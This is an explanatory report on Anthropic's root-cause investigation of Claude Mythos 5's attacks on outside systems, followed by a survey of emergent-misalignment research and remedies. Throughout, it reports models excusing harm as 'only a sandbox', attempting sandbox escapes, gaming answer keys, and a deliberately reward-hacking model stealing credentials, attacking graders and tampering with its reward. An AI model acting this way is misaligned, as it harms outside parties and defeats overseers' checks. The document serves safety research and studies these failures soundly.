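Replays begin with a finished model, so they couldn't show Anthropic where in training Claude Mythos 5's behavior came from. In its September assessment, Anthropic also compared Mythos 5 with its other models, searched Mythos 5's reinforcement learning records, and compared two models that had split partway through training. It found flawed tasks and a safeguard it had left out, but no single root cause.

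The search was mainly for the origin of the biased reasoning, which Anthropic found especially concerning. In the replays, signs that the targets were real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did, so even a full explanation of the biased reasoning might not explain the attacks.

### Scores on 12 scenarios

Anthropic wrote 12 scenarios that drew biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other models. In some, the model could finish a narrow task by publishing a malicious package or attacking machines outside its permitted network. Anthropic ran each scenario five times per model, and a grader model scored the reasoning from 1 (most aligned) to 10. In one severe example, a model argued that publishing a package to a registry "isn't really 'attacking' the registry". In another, a model explained away security certificate dates that suggested its target was real. Staff who read individual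 transcripts found the scores well calibrated.

Two of Anthropic's other tests make a useful comparison. The simulated capture-the-flag test counted runs with severe harm. The other test gave models ordinary programming tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

| Model | Mean score for biased reasoning | Runs with severe harm | Runs with an attempted sandbox escape |
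|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4.5 to 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 4.5 to 4.7 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 1.7 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic concluded that biased reasoning has decreased over time, and the two newest models do score best. But the decline was not steady. Mythos Preview came before Mythos 5 and scored much better than it, at 2.4.

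The table also shows that biased reasoning poorly explains what was unusual about Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 reasoned at least as badly but did severe harm about a quarter as often. Older models may have lacked the skill for some attacks, but faking an identity takes little skill, and Anthropic also counted that as severe harm. Mythos 5 stood out for its readiness to harm outsiders, not for trying to leave a sandbox, which Sonnet 4.6 did in 70% of runs.

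### Two searches of the training records

Anthropic next looked for biased reasoning in RL episodes (single attempts at a training task). It used language models to flag episodes in which the model being trained recognized a constraint, argued its way around it and then violated it.

| Model | Flagged early in RL | Midway | Late | Mean score on the 12 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 2.4 |
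| Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.1 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 1.6 |

These were mild cases, and Anthropic found nothing in training nearly as severe as the incident. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes from Mythos 5's training, the model argued that the tests would not check for a violation. In another 15.5%, it guessed at the answer key. It once worked out that the correct answer was 7, then gave 6 because it expected the key to list 6.

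The mild cases did not predict the severe ones. Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of mild cases of the four models late in training, but the worst score on the 12 scenarios. The rates are not strictly comparable because the models trained on different mixes of tasks, and Anthropic also said it was unclear how closely the two kinds of reasoning are related.

A second search looked for the excuse Mythos 5 had used in the incident. In about 0.025% of its RL episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying that the environment was simulated. Most came from tasks in which Claude operates a website or application through its screen. Flaws in some of the tasks made the intended solution unavailable, and the model then fabricated data, guessed large numbers of passwords or reset other people's accounts. In one case it noted that paying for a ticket with a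 colleague's credit card might be financial misuse, then did so because "it's a sandbox anyway".

Within the relevant families of tasks, the rate of these excuses fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training. Opus 5 ended its training at 0.21%, yet it attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in later tests. Exposure to these tasks alone therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

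In training, the model was right that the websites were fake. Anthropic suggests that its models may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so many of their training environments are simulations. That assumption can be hard to overturn. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 situations a model has encountered were simulated, and it then sees evidence that is 100 times more likely in a real system than in a simulation. The chance that it is in a simulation is still about 91% (999 ÷ 1,099).

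This could account for some of the bias, but fresh copies of Mythos 5 with the same training judged most of the outputs from the incident to be real. They had not read the prompt, which falsely said there was no internet access, and had not spent hours on the task. The assumption also can't explain the recklessness, because a model that puts the chance of a real victim at 9% has a good reason to stop.

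### What falling rates rule out

If Mythos 5 had regularly earned more reward by arguing around a rule than by obeying it, RL should have made such episodes more common. The Price equation implies the same, and Soubki and colleagues found that estimates based on it closely tracked the changes they measured in language models. The fall from 3.4% to 2.0% is therefore good evidence that Mythos 5's training as a whole did not directly reinforce the biased reasoning that Anthropic's classifiers could detect.

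Training could still have caused the problem in several ways. An average can fall while the rate rises in a small group of tasks. Suppose 2% of episodes come from flawed tasks. If biased reasoning rises from 5% to 20% in those tasks and falls from 3.4% to 1.6% in all others, the overall rate falls from 3.4% to 2.0%. A model trained this way could learn to obey rules when it can finish its task and to argue around them when it can't, and the capture-the-flag tests put Mythos 5 in the second situation. Anthropic broke down the rates for the simulation excuse by family of tasks and found a fall there too, but it published no similar breakdown for the other forms.

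The classifiers also depend on what a model writes, so a fall in the rate can mean that the model stopped making excuses or only stopped writing them down. The second possibility is becoming more serious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the newer Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

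The habit may also predate RL. Opus 5 scored 4.4 on the 12 scenarios early in its RL and 1.7 at the end, so it probably had the habit before RL and lost most of it during training. If Mythos 5 started out the same way and its training did less to correct the habit, the rate would fall but the finished model would still be biased. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, uses a simple mathematical model to study how a model's state before RL affects the result. One of its themes is that common tendencies become more common. RL can only reward behavior that the model produces, so a tendency that is already common gets more chances to be rewarded.

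Finally, RL could have strengthened another trait that led to biased reasoning only later. Rewarding a model for finishing difficult tasks teaches it to persist. A persistent model finds a legitimate solution to most training tasks and needs no excuse, but it does need an excuse to keep going in a 30-hour hacking test with no permitted solution. The rate of excuses in training might therefore never rise, even as the persistence behind the later attacks grew stronger.

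### The version that Anthropic passed over

Anthropic includes some RL tasks, which it calls alignment environments, specifically to teach its models to respect limits. For example, it may take an ordinary task and make it impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle. The model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

Anthropic had early versions of a few such environments when it trained Mythos 5. It was unsure of their quality, and had very little evidence that they helped and weak evidence that they made the model lazier. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. The version without them also had updated rewards that penalized unnecessary clarifying questions.

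In Anthropic's evaluations, the model trained without the environments scored slightly worse on alignment. The difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, and the model scored about as well as Mythos Preview. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it as Mythos 5.

Anthropic now calls the removal a mistake based on imperfect information. After further experiments, it no longer thinks the environments were a major cause of laziness. It thinks their absence likely contributed to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned compared with later models.

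OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o, when it gave more weight to users' preference for a version than to testers' vague sense that something was off. At Anthropic, staff had favorable impressions despite warning signs in the evaluations. A rule to trust numbers over impressions, or the reverse, would have helped only one of the companies. Both lacked a test for the behavior that later caused trouble. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it investigated the incidents.

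A later experiment compared two models trained from the same checkpoint, taken midway through Mythos 5's RL. The checkpoint had a mean score of 5.2 for biased reasoning. The model trained from it with more alignment environments scored 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

The effect of the extra environments is the 1.3-point gap between the two finished models. The drop from 5.2 to 2.8 is nearly twice as large, but Mythos 5 also dropped by almost half that much.

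Even the 1.3 points may have more than one cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether the better model is the version it had passed over or a later one trained on its expanded set of environments. If it is the earlier version, the two models also differed in the penalty for clarifying questions. That penalty is worth testing separately, because a model that has learned to ask fewer questions may also ask for permission less often.

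A lower score for biased reasoning is also not the same as a lower rate of attacks. To measure that rate, Anthropic could start the better model from the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package and count how often it publishes the package. Anthropic published such replays for eight other models but not for the better model.

### Can an omitted safeguard be a root cause?

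Omitting a safeguard can't produce a behavior by itself. The shared checkpoint scored 5.2 before the two versions separated, so the recklessness was already present. The missing environments explain why Mythos 5 kept so much of it.

The missing training environments partly pass the removal test, since adding them lowered the score, though not to the bottom of the scale. Their absence may reasonably explain why Mythos 5 behaved worse than its successors, but it doesn't explain well why Mythos 5 behaved worse than its predecessors. Opus 4.7 is older and was presumably trained without these environments too, but it did severe harm far less often.

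An investigator using CAST, Google's method of looking for inadequate controls, would treat the omission as a central finding and ask why it seemed acceptable at the time. Anthropic's answer is that it had an unproven safeguard, a plausible worry about usability and no measurement of the behavior at stake. This is useful to other companies because any company that adds a new safety measure to its training will face the same situation, without good evidence about the measure when it first becomes available.

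The omission is therefore a contributing factor, and perhaps the one most worth fixing. Calling it the root cause would be risky if it led Anthropic to stop searching. The environments reduce a habit whose origin is unknown, and the habit may survive in situations they don't cover.

### A model trained on 80 exploitable environments

Reward hacking could have produced the attacks more directly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports that flawed training environments, meaning tasks that a model can cheat on or can solve only by cheating, have contributed disproportionately to misaligned behavior. Anthropic tested the effects of such tasks by deliberately using them in training.

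In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a variant of Opus on 80 of Anthropic's RL environments. In each environment, either a model had cheated during a real training run or reviewers had found a way to cheat. The researchers called the model Hacker-Opus and placed it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents, with another language model playing the outside world.

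One simulation resembled the incident at the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers told Hacker-Opus that it had access to the real internet and that nothing outside the test was in scope. It attacked other organizations' systems anyway, even after describing them as real.

Another resembled the Hugging Face intrusion. Hacker-Opus attacked an internal package manager, stole credentials, spread through a computing cluster, tried to fetch the answer key through Hugging Face, and tried to take over the grader. In a third, Hacker-Opus found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but had stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked the site, decided that it appeared real, and attacked.

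The researchers' starting checkpoint never made an unauthorized attack. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face scenario that Anthropic ran for its September assessment, the model trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs, and eight production models, including Mythos 5, attacked in none. Production models also undergo extensive RL, so RL in general does not explain the difference.

Hacker-Opus tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. But where there was no clear grader and no high reward for bad behavior, it appeared aligned. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. They warn that its problems would be hard to detect with ordinary evaluations. A company that checks for reward hacking with ordinary conversations could easily approve such a model.

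### Whether cheating caused Mythos 5's attacks

The experiment shows that training on exploitable tasks can make a model attack real-looking targets, but not that this happened to Mythos 5. Establishing that would require finding out whether Mythos 5 was trained on such tasks, how much, and whether other parts of its training also contributed.

Mythos 5 probably trained on some exploitable environments. Anthropic says that some flawed environments escaped detection and that others stayed in training longer because human reviewers wrongly dismissed them as false positives. During a month-long freeze on changes that spring, Anthropic flagged over 10% of its environments, some for reward hacking and others for broken tasks or wrong settings. But it has not said how many exploitable environments Mythos 5 trained on or how often it cheated in them. Hacker-Opus, by contrast, trained on a high concentration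 of them. Training other copies with 5, 20 and 40 such environments mixed into a normal run would show whether a small number has an effect.

The two models also behaved differently. In Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag tests, Mythos 5 did severe harm only when it described the systems or the people as fake. Hacker-Opus attacked targets it had just described as real, and its reasoning focused strongly on getting a high score. Mythos 5 may have had a weaker form of the same disposition that led to harm only when the model had an excuse, or it may have had a different disposition that happened to lead to similar actions. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it wasn't designed to produce biased reasoning.

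Anthropic itself is cautious about blaming reward hacking. Qi and colleagues call it a "plausible risk factor" behind the recent incidents. Anthropic suspects that its incidents were at least partly related to flawed environments, but does not believe that cheating was the sole cause. In the September assessment, it said reward hacking was probably the main reason its models differ in how often they try to leave a sandbox, but that it had not confirmed this.

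To confirm that cheating during training caused Mythos 5's attacks, Anthropic would have to train the model again without the exploitable environments and change nothing else. Starting from the shared checkpoint would take less compute than repeating the whole run, but it would not test the effect of what the model had learned before that point. If the new model still attacked as often, cheating after the checkpoint would be an unlikely cause. If it attacked half as often, cheating would be one cause among several.

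### Causes spread across the weights

A faulty line of code has a location. The cause of a model's behavior often has none, and engineers describe it as distributed in the weights. The phrase has a fairly exact meaning. For small changes, the effect of training on any tendency is roughly a sum over all the weights:

change in the tendency ≈ g₁Δ₁ + g₂Δ₂ + … + gₙΔₙ

Each Δ is how much training changed one weight, and each g is how strongly the tendency responds to that weight. Suppose a billion weights each contribute an equal share. An engineer who restores a million of them to their old values undoes only 0.1% of the change in the tendency. Undoing all of it means restoring every weight, which amounts to rolling back to the earlier checkpoint.

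The cause can be spread across training in the same way. Each batch of examples or episodes changes many weights slightly, and these changes add up. A tendency may come from 100,000 episodes, none of which had a noticeable effect by itself or would look suspicious to a reviewer.

Some behaviors are less diffuse. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a blog post by testingthewaters (2026), summarizes work by the interpretability company Goodfire on neurons, the small units of calculation inside a model. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity in one type of model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. This suggests that a fairly small part of the network accounts for most of the model's prediction on any given text, though the part varies from text to text. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the finding also holds for their private models.

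### Tracing a behavior to training data

Researchers use training-data attribution to look for the examples that made a behavior more likely. The most reliable method is to leave an example out, train the model again and see what changes, but testing every example in a dataset of 300,000 this way would take 300,000 training runs. Researchers therefore estimate the effects, for instance by checking whether training on an example moves the weights in a direction that strengthens the behavior.

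Goodfire managed this in 2026 with Olmo 3, a model from the research institute Ai2. Olmo had been trained on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. According to Ai2, this training improved the model's general abilities but also made it more willing to answer harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer discouraged it. It then altered the data and measured whether the model became less willing to answer harmful requests while keeping its other gains.

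The method also found a change that nobody would have thought to test for. Training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. This example is trivial, but the ability to find changes without knowing to test for them is important, because Anthropic began measuring biased reasoning only after the incidents drew attention to it.

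Goodfire could do this because Ai2 publishes the data, training recipes and checkpoints from several stages. Ai2 has an interest in promoting its open models, but the point about access is hard to dispute. Researchers outside Anthropic don't have comparable access to Mythos 5.

Even Anthropic would find it harder to trace a behavior back to RL than to Olmo's pairs of answers. In RL, the model writes its own outputs, which change as it learns, so there is no fixed list of examples to remove one by one. An investigator can remove an environment instead, but a single environment may teach the model both to write better code and to cheat.

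*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports a preliminary result that documents discussing Claude's tendency to cheat could make a model cheat more or less, even though the documents contained no examples of cheating. If the result holds, text that only describes a behavior can change how often a model does it, and a search of the training data for episodes in which Mythos 5 acted recklessly would miss such a cause.

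The signal can also be too faint to see. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) notes that asking a language model to pick out the responsible documents can work well when the behavior is obvious in them, but becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across a dataset. Models that learn from another model's answers can inherit its unwanted traits even after researchers remove the answers that plainly show them. For the same reason, OpenAI's removal of creature words from its data would not necessarily have removed the goblin habit. Rosser and colleagues developed a method that could identify the trait in a test dataset without being told what it was. However, they knew that someone had planted a trait there, whereas an investigator of Mythos 5 doesn't know whether the data contains one.

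### Comparing checkpoints

Comparing checkpoints narrows down when in training a behavior became more common. If it is rare in one checkpoint and common in the next, something in the training between them probably strengthened it. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, used checkpoints to study whether RL teaches models to care about pleasing their grader. They took versions of a model from different points in one RL run, taught each that its grader wanted one thing and another authority wanted something else, and checked which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

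The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 before and after RL and did not find the effect. This might be due to differences in the amount or variety of RL, or in the models themselves.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026 by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research and other organizations, gives a reason to suspect that varied training contributed. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical description of the training pressures that make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

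Suppose a run has 10,000 episodes divided evenly among 10 tasks. A trick that works in only one task can earn a reward in up to 1,000 episodes. With 1,000 tasks, it can do so in only 10. A general strategy, such as working out what the grader checks, can earn a reward in all 10,000 episodes in both cases. Adding tasks therefore gives the model less practice at each trick, but no less at the general strategy. An earlier analysis, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety let reward-seeking dominate by the end even when it was very rare at the start.

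If this is right, a harmful disposition may come from the training mix as a whole. Removing any one of the 1,000 tasks would leave 999 that favor the same strategy, so no task would pass the removal test even though the tasks together caused the disposition. A fix would have to change something the tasks share, such as how they are scored. This is still mostly a prediction about one kind of trait, and nobody has publicly applied the framework to Mythos 5. Van der Weij and colleagues aim to measure such pressures directly, which would help show whether Mythos 5's rates fell everywhere or rose in some tasks and fell in others.

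### Looking inside the model

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have become less ambitious about interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and turned to problems where it could make measurable progress. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to fully understand how models work. Complete explanations had proven difficult, and the team now favors work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

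Root-cause analysis is one of the team's new priorities. Lindsey writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which details of the situation drove its decision. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into sentences can help with both, although they are not reliable enough to be the main defense. They show the finished model's state during an incident but don't show how training produced that state.

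Comparing two sets of weights comes closer to answering the second question. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Researchers had deliberately given the fine-tuned models hidden behaviors, and the neurons helped an auditor discover those behaviors. The paper also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. When a behavior depends on a reused function, fine-tuning is only part of the explanation.

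Known, planted behaviors are easier to find than a disposition that may or may not have emerged over a long RL run. Still, Anthropic has unusually good material for a comparison of this kind, because it has the finished Mythos 5, a better-behaved model trained from the same checkpoint, and the checkpoint itself. Neurons that changed in only one of the two finished models would suggest what the alignment environments had altered. Engineers could then make the same change in Mythos 5 and replay the incident. If the attacks stopped, the engineers would have found a mechanism that mattered, but they would still have to work out which part of the training had shaped it.

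## Undoing a learned behavior: emergent misalignment experiments and the choice of rollback

Anthropic never established exactly what in training made Mythos 5 reckless, so nobody can say which repair would have fixed it. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers introduce the cause themselves. The best-known example is research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects.

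### A misbehavior with a known cause

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

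Most of its answers were still normal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that 20% were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had picked afterward for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the fairer estimate.

Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model. One learned from the same requests answered with secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. The educational control is more informative because its code was just as insecure. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference came from what the code implied about the assistant. Someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program probably means harm, but someone who supplies them to a teacher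 on request does not.

The insecure code does well on two of the three tests of a root cause, since adding it causes the misbehavior and replacing it with secure code prevents it. The third test, comparison with other models, gives mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, so the insecure code is a sufficient cause only in some models. Other bad data, such as wrong medical advice, has the same effect on much smaller models.

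### Persona features and persona vectors

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the change inside the model. They first showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also causes emergent misalignment. RL with a grader that rewards wrong answers causes it too, so a model can become misaligned this way without copying bad examples.

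They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had grown most during fine-tuning and tested them by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activity while it writes:

h′ = h + c·v

Here h is the activity at one layer of the model, v is the direction of the feature, and c is the strength of the adjustment. A positive c strengthens the feature and a negative c weakens it.

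Wang and colleagues named the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona". It responds most to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave. Weakening it almost completely suppressed the misbehavior in the model trained on insecure code, but not in one trained on bad legal information. Their explanation is that fine-tuning on insecure code makes one of the malicious characters from pretraining more prominent, which also brings out the character's other habits.

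The toxic persona is only part of the mechanism. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features had weakened in the misaligned models, and that strengthening some of them again also restored good behavior. Steering can make responses incoherent or cause them to stop abruptly, and OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) says that adding a single direction can feel like a "blunt instrument".

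Anthropic's persona vectors apply the same idea to traits chosen in advance, such as sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. Researchers obtain each vector by comparing the model's activity under contrasting prompts. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to use it. Engineers can subtract the vector whenever the model runs, or add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterward.

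Using a vector to add an unwanted trait during training can reduce how much of that trait the model learns. Suppose that fitting the training examples takes 10 units of sycophancy and the vector supplies eight. Training then needs to put only about two units into the weights, and these are all that remain when the engineers remove the vector. The real process is less exact. In one of Tang and colleagues' tests, the model still invented facts in 77% of answers at the strongest setting.

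The same setting had a much bigger effect on the share of harmful requests that succeeded against this model, which fell from 72% to 4%. The vector may have counteracted damage that the fine-tuning data had done to the model's refusals. A sycophancy vector had the opposite side effect in another model, raising the share from 8.2% to 11.9%, although that model's results on a second safety test improved slightly. General knowledge scores moved by less than five points throughout, so engineers who checked only those would have noticed little. Each result comes from a single training run, and the smaller differences may be chance.

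### Repairing the model with more training

The most encouraging result in this research is that a little training seems to reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o that had learned from 6,000 insecure programs on secure ones, and about 120 examples brought its misalignment score to practically zero. Using a similar number of correct answers about health instead, a subject unrelated to the original fault, brought the score down to 0.5%.

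The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated data mainly suppresses the spread of the bad behavior, while data from the original subject goes further toward reversing what the model learned. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps.

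The speed of recovery may also be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover almost at once, but the researchers found that a difference in the length of the training answers explained most of the recovery. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a repair that worked on a model trained on risky financial advice but had no effect on one trained on bad medical advice. The repair seemed to work by restoring an ability that the financial data had damaged and the medical data had not.

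*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) gives better evidence that the content of the new training matters. Epifano trained a 14-billion-parameter model on an equal mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. Afterward, 28.5% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. Epifano then trained it further on 1,712 examples of one of three kinds, with answers of similar length.

| Further training | Misaligned answers afterward |
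|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% |
| Corrected answers to the original medical questions | 2.4% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |

In the last row, the repair worked about as well without the questions that had caused the misalignment. This result matters most for a real incident because a company wouldn't need to find every bad example. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested 12 kinds of repair data on models with 12 different sources of misalignment, and most combinations left little misalignment on general questions.

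### What a repair leaves behind

Testing a repaired model with general questions may miss misalignment that remains. To repair the insecure-code GPT-4o, Dubiński and colleagues trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, and it then passed the standard test almost perfectly. When they added a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string, as in a programming task, the rate of misaligned answers was 10 times as high.

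The rate of bad answers was still only 0.41%. The researchers collected 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three models, so roughly 10 of 2,400 answers were bad, compared with one under the ordinary prompt. An unmodified GPT-4o gave none. The effect is real but small, and most of it came from two of the questions.

Diluting the bad data worked much worse than training on good data afterward. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed 20% insecure code with 80% ordinary conversation, the model seemed fine on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when given the programming prompt. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were poisoned fish recipes. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

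Even the educational control had a hidden fault. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1 on the control's data and asked it the standard questions with a note that the user was preparing class materials. It gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o, the model Betley and colleagues had used. The original finding therefore holds better for GPT-4o than for GPT-4.1.

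They also tried inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to behave badly to each bad training example so that the model learns to misbehave only when told to. They then tested the models with a prompt almost identical to two of the three instructions that xAI deleted from Grok's system prompt in July 2025. The GPT-4.1 models trained this way on insecure code showed especially high rates of misalignment, while an ordinary GPT-4.1 showed none. The test questions were much milder than the threads on X, and the prompt lacked the third instruction, but the result is some evidence that such a prompt causes misalignment only in a susceptible model.

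A repaired model can also relearn bad behavior more easily. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained small models to misbehave, repaired them until they scored about as well as before, and then exposed them to the bad data again. The longer the first round of bad training had been, the faster the models relearned the behavior. The repaired weights evidently differed from the originals in a way that did not show up in the behavioral score.

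Repeated repairs don't return a model to its original state, either. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) put models through five rounds of harmful and corrective training. Their usefulness declined modestly, and training on the same dataset with its preferences reversed did not undo the original effect. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), blocking the features responsible for misalignment prevented it during one pass through the bad data, but it returned when training continued, apparently because the model developed a way around the block.

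Going by these results, a company that doesn't know the cause can still repair the model with fairly general good data, but it needs prompts that resemble the bad data to check the repair properly. Anthropic would not know which prompts to use for Mythos 5.

### Deleting bad data before training again

Retraining without the data that caused the behavior seems to be the most thorough repair, but it depends on removing nearly all of that data. When Epifano deleted half of the bad medical answers before training a new model, misalignment fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. Correcting the same answers instead lowered it to 14.1%.

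Deletion did so little partly because the bad advice had made up half of the data. After Epifano deleted half of the bad advice, it still made up a third of the remaining data, which was enough to teach the behavior. The corrected answers instead taught the model to do the opposite in the same situations.

The same pattern appeared in a model trained on examples of reward hacking. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples left its cheating score unchanged, while replacing them with honest attempts lowered it from 63.5 to about 42 on a scale of 100.

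Developers working with their own data must also find the examples that taught the behavior. Epifano summarizes a study by Lee and colleagues of seven behaviors that Ai2's model Olmo 3 acquired in fine-tuning. For six of them, removing the documents that looked most responsible worked no better than removing random ones. Another group removed the suspected prompts from a Gemini model's fine-tuning data, but two traits remained. Those traits disappeared when the researchers kept the prompts and replaced the answers with another model's.

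An engineer who deletes a suspected cause, retrains the model and still sees the behavior could therefore wrongly rule out that cause if the deletion was incomplete.

### Eight remedies compared

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, because companies seldom publish them.

| Remedy | Speed | What it removes | What else it changes | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Hours | A trigger in the prompt, or some of the behavior | Other answers given under the same prompt | Rerun the triggering conversations with both prompts |
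| Output filter | Hours with an existing detector, otherwise weeks | The bad outputs it recognizes | Blocks some good outputs | Count missed bad outputs and blocked good ones |
| Return to an earlier model | About a day | Whatever only the newer model learned | Loses the newer model's improvements | Test the older model for the same fault |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Days or more, to repeat the training | Everything learned since the checkpoint | Loses the useful learning too | Test the checkpoint, then watch the new run |
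| Corrective fine-tuning | Hours to train, days to test | Most of the visible behavior | Style and perhaps some abilities | Use prompts that resemble the bad data |
| Adjusting internal activity | Hours, once researchers have a direction | Part of the behavior, while the adjustment is on | Refusals and coherence | Test other safety behavior as well as the target |
| Retraining without the cause | Weeks or months | The behavior, if the cause is right and the removal complete | Many small things across the model | Compare with a matched model that had the cause |
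| Withdrawal | Minutes to hours | All use of the model | Users lose the product | Confirm that no copy receives traffic |

Prompt edits, filters and withdrawal are mitigations, so teams can use them before they know the cause. After its July incidents, for example, Anthropic built a filter to detect a model trying to escape its test environment. The filter blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

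Such a filter is less safe to use during RL, because the model will learn to get past it if doing so earns more reward. To avoid creating that incentive, Anthropic modified the version it uses in training.

The longer-lasting remedies depend more on the last column. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents showed. It has since added tests for those behaviors, including a broken hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These tests are suitable for checking whether the known fault has been repaired, but passing them is much weaker evidence of how the model behaves in other situations that encourage overstepping.

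When a released model has an ordinary fault, a sensible sequence is to mitigate it first, return to an older model if a sound one exists, and prepare corrective training in the meantime. Full retraining makes sense mainly when the cause is well established or the company was about to train a new model anyway.

### Three days of Mythos Preview's training

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview. This is the closest published equivalent of a software rollback applied to a model's weights, and it worked under unusually good conditions.

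Engineers had noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. The habit had spread from training tasks that did mention one, much as mentions of goblins had spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. The engineers had also noticed that the model was earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

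Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the training environments so that the model would not learn them again, and resumed the run. The environments had to change because a training run starts learning again immediately after a rollback, unlike a web service, which keeps running the old code. The same rewards would probably have taught the model the same habits.

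The rollback mainly lost three days of computing and whatever useful things the model had learned in that time. Users lost nothing because the model was still in training. Anthropic would have lost much more if it had noticed later. It had found Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat only late in training, when going back far enough would have meant discarding much of the run.

Choosing the checkpoint takes some judgment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. Stopping one run of DeepSeek-V3.1 after eight of its 40 steps would have kept 93% of the skill the developer wanted, with no measurable misalignment.

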